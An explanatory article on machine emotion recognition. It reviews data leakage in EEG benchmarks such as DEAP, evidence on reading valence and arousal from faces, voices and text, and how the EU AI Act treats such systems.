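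DEAP has 40 one-minute recordings per person, each with a single rating that researchers usually split into high or low. That is very few examples for training a neural network, so many researchers cut each recording into one-second segments, which makes 2,400 per person. They give every segment the label of its video.

If researchers then assign the segments to training and test data at random, most of the minute that each tested second came from will be in the training data. With nine tenths of the segments used for training, that is about 53 of the other 59 seconds. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that recordings made close together in time share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the brain's background state. The network can learn to recognise the minute and return its label without learning anything about emotion. This is a form of data leakage, in which information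 from the test set gets into training.

Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*. They classified valence on DEAP with a basic method that gives each segment the majority label of the five most similar training segments. Accuracy was about 53% with whole minutes, above 90% with six segments per minute, and nearly 100% with 60. When they kept all segments from the same minute in either the training or the test data, accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of segments.

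They then put an EEG cap on a watermelon. After recording for more than an hour, they cut out 40 one-minute "trials", gave them random labels and ran the same analysis. Accuracy rose in the same way.

Khan and colleagues also tested two less obvious leaks. Choosing the most informative features from all the data, including the test data, raised DEAP valence accuracy from 62.2% to 77.4%. Tuning the model's settings on the test data raised it from 62.5% to 84.4%, and raised accuracy on the watermelon data from 50.5% to 77.6%. They reviewed 101 journal papers on DEAP from 2017 to 2023 and judged that 88 had at least one such error, and that 58 had mixed segments. Written descriptions are difficult to judge, and some papers may have used better methods than they described, but the problem is clearly common. It continues in *Multiscale Temporal-Spectral-Spatial EEG Learning With Modality-Specific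 and Modality-Invariant Representations for Emotion Recognition* (2026), which divides one-second segments at random within each person.

Errors in the labels are another reason to distrust a score of 99%. If ratings are normally distributed around the cut and have a reliability of 0.9, which would be excellent for a single rating, even a system that measured feelings perfectly would match only about 90% of the labels.

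### Recognising the video

Even when each minute of recording is kept whole, information can leak from the training data to the test data, because everyone in DEAP watched the same 40 videos. In *DEAP DIVE*, Hoffsommer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to place each recording in one of the four quadrants of the valence-arousal plane. With 12 EEG electrodes, it was right 90% of the time on average. However, recordings from the same person could be in both the training and test data, and the researchers also used the test data to decide when to stop training.

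In most of their experiments, Hoffsommer and colleagues labeled each recording with the quadrant that DEAP's makers had assigned to the video, not the viewer's own rating. A network could therefore succeed by working out which video was playing. When they tested one sensor at a time, a network using only the channel for horizontal eye movements scored about 70%, and did equally well on people who were not in the training data. With each viewer's own rating as the label, the score fell to about 43%. Viewers' eyes follow what happens on the screen, so the network probably used the eye movements to identify the video.

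The two kinds of label put 671 of the 1,280 recordings in different quadrants, so a system that perfectly recognised the intended emotion of each video would have been wrong about the viewer more than half the time.

### Results on unseen people

A fairer test is to train a model on all participants but one, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding*, did this on four datasets and held out groups of 12 or 15 people on a fifth. The results they report for other models come partly from their own runs and partly from earlier papers.

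| Dataset | Task | New model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP | High or low valence | 61.7% | 50.1% to 54.7% |
| FACED | High or low valence | 64.5% | 55.2% to 63.4% |
| DREAMER | High or low valence | 67.1% | 57.7% to 61.4% |
| MAHNOB-HCI | High or low valence | 71.4% | 53.0% to 58.7% |
| SEED | Positive or negative film clip | 92.8% | 61.2% to 83.4% |

On DEAP, the other models performed close to chance, although methods that mix segments score above 90% on the same recordings. The new model's 61.7% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between its predictions and the ratings, if both are normally distributed around the cutoff. On DREAMER, accuracy overstates the model's performance. Its F1 for pleasant states was only 0.328, so it identified them poorly.

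SEED is easier because its clips were meant to be clearly positive or negative, and He and colleagues left out the neutral ones. In both SEED and DEAP, the test person had watched the same clips as the people in the training data, so a model could still benefit from recognising a clip. A stricter test would hold out the videos as well as the person.

A model that works on new people may still fail on a different group. He and colleagues tested a model on recordings of people watching positive and neutral videos. It reached 80.2% when trained on healthy people and tested on other healthy people, and 70.4% when both groups had depression. When trained on healthy people and tested on people with depression, it fell to 59.1%. This matters because mental health is one of the uses developers most often propose.

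In a competition run by the Emotion Physiology and Experience Collaboration (EPiC), teams of machine-learning researchers received eight body signals and continuous ratings of valence and arousal, and tested their models on new moments, people, emotions and videos. One entry, by D'Amelio et al. (2023), predicted arousal better than valence. Coles, Mercado Diaz and colleagues (2025), who report the overall results in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, judged it premature to draw a conclusion about emotion and the body because different teams' results supported opposite conclusions. One team's success or failure is therefore weak evidence about whether body signals carry information about emotion.

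### Better features, personal models and context

Defenders of body signals can reply that the methods are still crude. In *Continuous Emotion Recognition Using EDA-Graphs*, Mercado-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2026) blame the way researchers summarise skin conductance. Their method rounds the signal to steps of 0.05 microsiemens, treats each level as a point in a network, connects nearby levels and computes 66 properties of the network. They tested it on 30 people who had rated their valence and arousal continuously while watching videos. Each test used a person whose data had played no part in training the model or choosing its settings. The typical error was 0.80 points for arousal and 0.71 for valence, on a scale from 0.5 to 9.5.

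These errors are lower than those of earlier models on the same data, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings varied. It is also odd that skin conductance predicted valence better than arousal, since older work ties skin conductance to arousal, and that adding heart, breathing and muscle signals made the predictions worse. The same skin-conductance approach reached 92.75% in sorting DEAP recordings into five emotional states. That is hard to reconcile with the 62% that He and colleagues reached for two states using EEG, so another group should repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

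Another defence is that each person needs their own model. Cuve and colleagues' results support this, because the links between body and feeling differed so much between viewers. But Khan and colleagues trained a basic classifier on 39 minutes of one person's labelled recordings, and it still scored about 52% on the fortieth minute. Hoemann and colleagues also analysed each person separately. A personal model would probably need labelled recordings from many occasions over several weeks, and its designers would have to test it on later days, since recordings from one session share the same drifts.

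Context is more promising. Bruin and colleagues' models worked best when they had, in effect, information about what the person was doing. A system in a car has this advantage because the driver is always sitting, so a faster heartbeat can't come from climbing stairs. The system should still be compared with one that uses only the situation. If everyone is tense while waiting to sing, a calendar entry for the singing predicts tension without any sensor.

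Better sensors seem less likely to improve accuracy than better labels. He and colleagues found that about six of SEED's 62 electrodes did almost as well as all of them. If Russell's 1980 estimate of 0.51 for the reliability of a single pleasure rating held for DEAP, even a system that detected each viewer's true feeling perfectly would match only about 75% of the high and low labels. The 62% accuracy on unseen people would then be nearly halfway between chance and that limit. Asking viewers to rate each video several times would raise the limit for every model.

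## Face, voice and text

Most emotion recognisers work from behaviour that other people can also see, hear or read. People use this behaviour to communicate, so a smile or a raised voice may show what someone feels, what they want others to think they feel, or both. Valence and arousal are good targets only if behaviour changes with them in much the same way across people and occasions.

### The faces of winners and losers

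Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov tested whether people can judge valence at emotional peaks, when it should be easiest to see, in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012). They used photographs of people experiencing moments such as victory, defeat, pain and grief. One group of 15 viewers saw only the faces, another saw only the bodies, and another saw both. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), which describes the experiments, the viewers who saw only faces did no better than chance, while the other two groups were far more accurate.

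The researchers then put faces from one situation onto bodies from the opposite one, and viewers mostly judged the feeling by the body. When people rated faces alone, they judged faces from good situations negative more often than faces from bad ones. Viewers seemed unaware of both effects, and 53% of those who saw face and body together said they had relied on the face.

This is a problem for datasets of cropped faces, such as the small grey pictures that Huo and Ge's annotators rated. If raters made the same mistake as these viewers, a network that predicted their labels perfectly would rate winners as less happy than losers.

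FORRT's replication record for *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions* lists a successful 2018 replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues. They confirmed that people rate winners' bodies as more positive than losers' bodies, which supports the claim about bodies but not the claim about faces. Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin (2026) found the effect on valence ratings again in five experiments, reported in *I react to bodies but not faces*, though FORRT records the overall outcome as mixed.

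The photographs captured single moments of extreme emotion, and milder feelings may be easier to read. Lang and colleagues found that activity in the muscles for frowning and smiling varied with people's valence ratings of the pictures they viewed. But they measured this activity with electrodes, which can detect contractions too faint for a camera.

### How often the expected expression appears

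Psychologists have more evidence on emotion categories than on valence. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined how often people make the face that the theory of basic emotions predicts, such as a scowl in anger. They drew on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional events, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31.

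Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, found an average link of only 0.13 between the two when they counted only full expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to them, calls the association in their data substantial, as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both can be right, because a correlation of 0.31 is respectable for a theory about people in general but accounts for only about 10% of the variance. It is therefore a weak basis for inferring one person's emotion at one moment.

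A recogniser also has to know how often people make the same face without the emotion, and most of the published studies do not report this. The missing figure matters a great deal. In Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Suppose that 5% of the people in a waiting room are angry, and that 5% of the others scowl because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. The chance that a scowling person is angry is then

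(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 21%

Software that detected every scowl perfectly would still be wrong about four people in five.

Predicting valence from a face requires fewer distinctions than predicting an emotion category, because a scowl and a grimace can both count as unpleasant. Carlos Crivelli and Alan Fridlund report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed gasp, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat. A system that labels the gasp as fear would be wrong there, but one that predicts valence and arousal might not be far off, since fear and anger have similar valence and arousal.

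Valence can be hard to read from smiles. Crivelli, Pilar Carrera and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols observed judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, gave the smile with raised cheeks that is supposed to show real happiness. A system that relied on this smile would have missed the happiness of most winners. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

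### Smiling passengers in a driving simulator

Face reading has an obvious use in self-driving cars, which could slow down when a passenger looks frightened. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself calmly or abruptly, and sometimes a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Participants continuously turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10 while a webcam recorded their faces.

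Participants used the knob to report clear discomfort when the car cornered and braked, and more when the driving style was abrupt, but their faces showed almost none of this. Of the 24 people whose faces the software could analyse, 15 had no detectable reaction to the critical event. Of the other 9, 8 showed a "happy" expression and 4 showed surprise, with some showing both, and fear was never the dominant emotion.

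The software looked only for emotion categories because Van Elburg and colleagues had found no study that detected valence and arousal from the face in this setting. Detecting valence and arousal instead would probably not have helped much. Faces that do not move reveal neither, and a system trained to link smiles with pleasure would have given the smiling passengers a high valence. Some of them may have been relieved or amused a moment later, since the knob also recorded relief after the braking, but the car needed a measure of how they felt during the braking.

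### Why voices carry arousal

The voice has a more direct link to arousal. An activated speaker tends to breathe harder and tense the muscles of the larynx, which makes the voice louder and higher, and usually speaks faster. These changes occur in both rage and delight, so they indicate arousal but not valence. Cues to valence are subtler. A smile slightly alters the sound by reshaping the mouth, and listeners can hear a sob or a laugh, but many pleasant and unpleasant remarks differ mainly in their words.

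For years, speech models predicted arousal better than valence, a difference that became known as the valence gap. On MSP-Podcast, a good earlier-generation network reached a CCC of 0.745 for arousal but only 0.377 for valence.

Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to largely close the gap between valence and arousal prediction from speech. Their best model had been pretrained on 63,000 hours of English speech with no emotion labels. In pretraining, the network receives recordings with short stretches hidden and learns to identify what is missing. Doing this well requires learning which sounds tend to follow which, and therefore something about words. Wagner and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on clips labelled for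 valence, arousal and dominance.

The arousal score stayed at 0.745, but the valence score rose to 0.635. The improvement came from pretraining, since a network with the same design but no pretraining scored 0.624 for arousal and only 0.123 for valence.

### Whether the networks hear the words

The improvement could have come from better recognition of tone of voice or from use of the words themselves. Wagner and colleagues tested this by having a neutral synthetic voice read transcripts of the test clips, so that any remaining emotion came from the words.

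| Network | Arousal, real voices | Valence, real voices | Valence, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older type of network | 0.658 | 0.248 | −0.003 |
| Pretrained, only the output layers trained on emotion | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.021 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.745 | 0.635 | 0.426 |

The fine-tuned network kept about two thirds of its valence score on a synthetic voice, which left it only the words. The version with frozen pretrained layers scored 0.400 on real voices but nearly zero on the synthetic voice, so it probably relied on sound alone. Tone of voice therefore seems to support a valence score of roughly 0.4, and the words add much of the rest. Adding a separate text model, which read automatic transcripts, raised the valence scores of most of the weaker networks but slightly lowered those of the two best, perhaps because the best networks already used the words.

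*Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with automatic transcripts, in which about a third of the words were wrong. Valence still reached 0.386, but arousal fell to 0.041, so the network's arousal score depended almost entirely on sound.

Another test gave the network short made-up comments about flights, read by the synthetic voice. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences like "That was an excellent flight" got an average valence of 0.69, and sentences with a word like "dreadful" got 0.40. Adding "not" to the unpleasant sentences should have raised their score, but lowered it slightly, to 0.37. The drop was not statistically significant, but a likely cause is that podcast clips with more negations tend to have slightly lower valence ratings, and the network seems to have learned to associate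 "not" with low valence.

Using the words is legitimate, because the listeners who made the labels heard them too, but it affects where a system will work. An icily polite passenger who says "wonderful, another delay" could get a high valence score from a system that relies on words. Accuracy also depends on the language, which may be why Halmai and Gosztolya's English network needed twice as much Mandarin speech to catch up on valence as on arousal. Two of the networks that Wagner and colleagues tested had been pretrained on many languages, and they scored only 0.448 and 0.359 for valence on English.

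### Other speakers, other recordings

Arousal prediction also generalizes better to new data. Wagner and colleagues tested their best network on the acted conversations of IEMOCAP without further training. Its arousal score fell from 0.745 to 0.663, and its valence score from 0.635 to 0.448.

When Wagner and colleagues added coughs, laughter and other non-speech human sounds as loud as the speaker's voice, the valence and arousal scores on MSP-Podcast both fell by more than 0.25. The scores hardly changed when those sounds were 20 decibels quieter than the voice.

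The scores also hide differences between speakers. When Wagner and colleagues scored 19 frequent speakers in MSP-Podcast separately, the best network did about equally well for most of them, but at least one speaker was hard for every network. Part of the difficulty may be that a loud or high voice is normal for some people. The system in *Developing a High-performance Framework* also learned to predict each speaker's identity and gender, which could help a network judge a voice against what is usual for that speaker.

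### Current scores for valence and arousal

All the scores below compare a system's predictions with observers' ratings.

| Recordings | Valence CCC | Arousal CCC |
|---|---|---|
| English podcasts (MSP-Podcast, main test set) | 0.722 | 0.724 |
| English podcasts (2025 challenge baseline) | 0.653 | 0.670 |
| English conversations improvised by actors (MSP-IMPROV) | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Spontaneous Finnish speech, sound only | 0.270 | 0.69 |
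| Spontaneous Finnish speech, sound and text | 0.428 | 0.69 |
| Faces in online videos (Aff-Wild2) | 0.510 | 0.615 |

The podcast scores are baselines from Busso and colleagues and from *Lessons Learnt*. The best scores on the actors' conversations come from *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), and the Finnish ones from *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026). The HSEmotion team produced the face scores, partly using other signals.

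Valence scores trail arousal scores in every row, although scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable. The gap has almost disappeared for English podcasts, which have by far the most labelled speech. It is still wide for Finnish, even though adding text improved valence scores a lot and did not improve arousal scores.

Progress in recognizing emotion from speech may be slowing. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, compared 43 audio networks and several text models and found diminishing returns since transformers arrived. They scored the models on emotion categories, so the finding may not fully apply to valence and arousal.

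### What a sentence's valence describes

In text the order reverses, and valence is easier to recognize than arousal. A valence score for a sentence has to describe someone's feeling or opinion. For example, a customer's message to an airline, "My mother wept when you cancelled her flight, but your agent was wonderful," conveys both the mother's distress and the customer's good opinion of the agent.

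| What the score might describe | Valence |
|---|---|
| The writer's opinion of the agent | Very high |
| The writer's opinion of the cancellation | Low |
| How the mother felt | Very low |
| How the writer feels now | Unclear, perhaps grateful and still upset |
| How the message makes its reader feel | Depends on whether the reader is the agent |

A single score for the whole message would probably fall near the middle and describe none of these well. Wagner and colleagues similarly distinguish sentiment, an attitude towards a particular thing, from valence, which describes how a person feels more generally. The two do overlap, as their podcast network reached a CCC of 0.539 when predicting sentiment in spoken film reviews, although it had never been trained on sentiment.

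In SemEval-2026 Task 3, systems score the valence and arousal of opinions in text. In one track, they score each aspect of a review separately, so an agent and a cancellation mentioned in the same review can get different scores. In another, they score a writer's stance on an issue. Yu and colleagues cite several entries built on large language models, some of which combine a language model with a smaller text network or use one to write extra training examples.

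SemEval-2026 Task 2 comes closer to measuring feelings. American service workers wrote essays at different times about how they were doing, and rated their own valence and arousal. Systems had to predict those ratings and how they changed. Because the labels are self-reports, a good score on this task would be better evidence that a system suits a well-being app than a good score on reviews. But most emails, unlike these essays, aren't about the writer's feelings, so a good score may not carry over to email.

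Arousal is harder to detect in text. Capital letters and exclamation marks help, but "I need to talk to you" could come from someone calm or frantic. The language models that rated texts for REGARD also matched people's ratings much less closely on arousal than on valence.

### From ratings to feelings

When observers provide the labels, voices are good evidence of arousal, words are good evidence of valence, and faces are moderately good evidence of both. Combining voice and text therefore makes sense in a call centre.

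In the MuSE monologues, El-Tawil and colleagues' audio model predicted listeners' ratings of arousal fairly well but speakers' own ratings hardly at all. Scores for predicting valence from transcripts fell only by half when self-reports replaced listeners' ratings. Arousal is easier than valence to predict from a voice if the goal is to match observers, but on this evidence it is less trustworthy if the goal is to learn what the speaker feels.

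The evidence from faces supports the same conclusion, since neither the winners' faces nor the passengers' faces showed how they felt. These studies were small and covered unusual moments, but no comparable evidence shows that ordinary video reliably reveals felt valence.

An airline that wants to send a supervisor to calls that sound bad can use a prediction of what listeners hear, without knowing what the passenger feels. That prediction isn't enough evidence to record in her file that she was distressed.

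### What context adds

People seldom judge a face or a voice alone. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors' faces varied widely within most of the 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent expressions. Viewers who saw a photograph with its scenario judged the emotion differently from viewers who saw the photograph alone.

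Machines can use context from the rest of the person's body, the conversation and the situation. Aviezer's photographs suggest that cropping to the face discards the most useful part of the picture. Schneider and colleagues' survey of datasets includes EMOTIC, which has ratings of valence and arousal for people shown in whole scenes. Some speaking turns appear in both MSP-Podcast and MSP-Conversation, and ratings made with and without the surrounding talk correlate at only about 0.5. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a network on the passenger's skin conductance and the simulated car's motion, which a car already measures, and its predictions correlated well with the risk that passengers reported.

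As with the people waiting to sing, though, the system's estimate may depend entirely on the situation, so that it predicts what most passengers would feel. This is often a good guess, and it may be enough for deciding when to brake more gently. But it will be wrong about the passenger who enjoys fast corners, whom the sensor was supposed to identify.

Context can mislead observers too. Viewers in Aviezer's experiments saw joy or misery in faces that gave no information about either, because they were inferring the emotion from the body. A rater who knows that a flight has been cancelled may hear anger in a flat voice. Raters who know the context are better informed, but their labels are also more likely to reflect what they expect.

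### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The preamble lists happiness, anger, excitement and satisfaction among its examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses that expression to infer an emotion.

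The preamble also expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person. It lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used almost the same three phrases in 2019 to describe the evidence on faces. That evidence concerned emotion categories, so it does not automatically apply to valence and arousal, though the later findings about arousal in voices raise a similar doubt.

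Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Other emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, with duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so developers need to check which date applies. A separate duty to tell people that such a system is analysing them took effect in August 2026.

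The Act does not mention valence or arousal. Inferring valence from a face or voice almost certainly counts as inferring an emotion, because satisfaction is on the Act's list of emotions and a valence score is close to a measure of it. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, "emotion" should also be read broadly, and general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify as a safety measure. Arousal is less clear. A drowsiness warning for drivers falls under the exclusion for fatigue, and a meter that reports only how loudly someone is speaking detects only a raised voice. But a score presented as showing how agitated a caller feels infers an emotion, whatever the vendor calls it. A vendor might argue that its system predicts only how listeners would rate the voice. That accurately describes the training, but it would be a weak defence if customers use the score to decide who is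 upset.

Words alone are not biometric data, and the guidelines exclude emotion analysis of written text from the definition. The same valence score could therefore fall under the Act if a network computes it from a recording but not from an email, even though the speech network relies heavily on the words.

The airline could legally score its passengers' voices, since under the guidelines the ban does not cover call centres that track customers' anger. But the recording also includes the agent's voice, and scoring that for valence and arousal would probably break the ban because the agent is at work.
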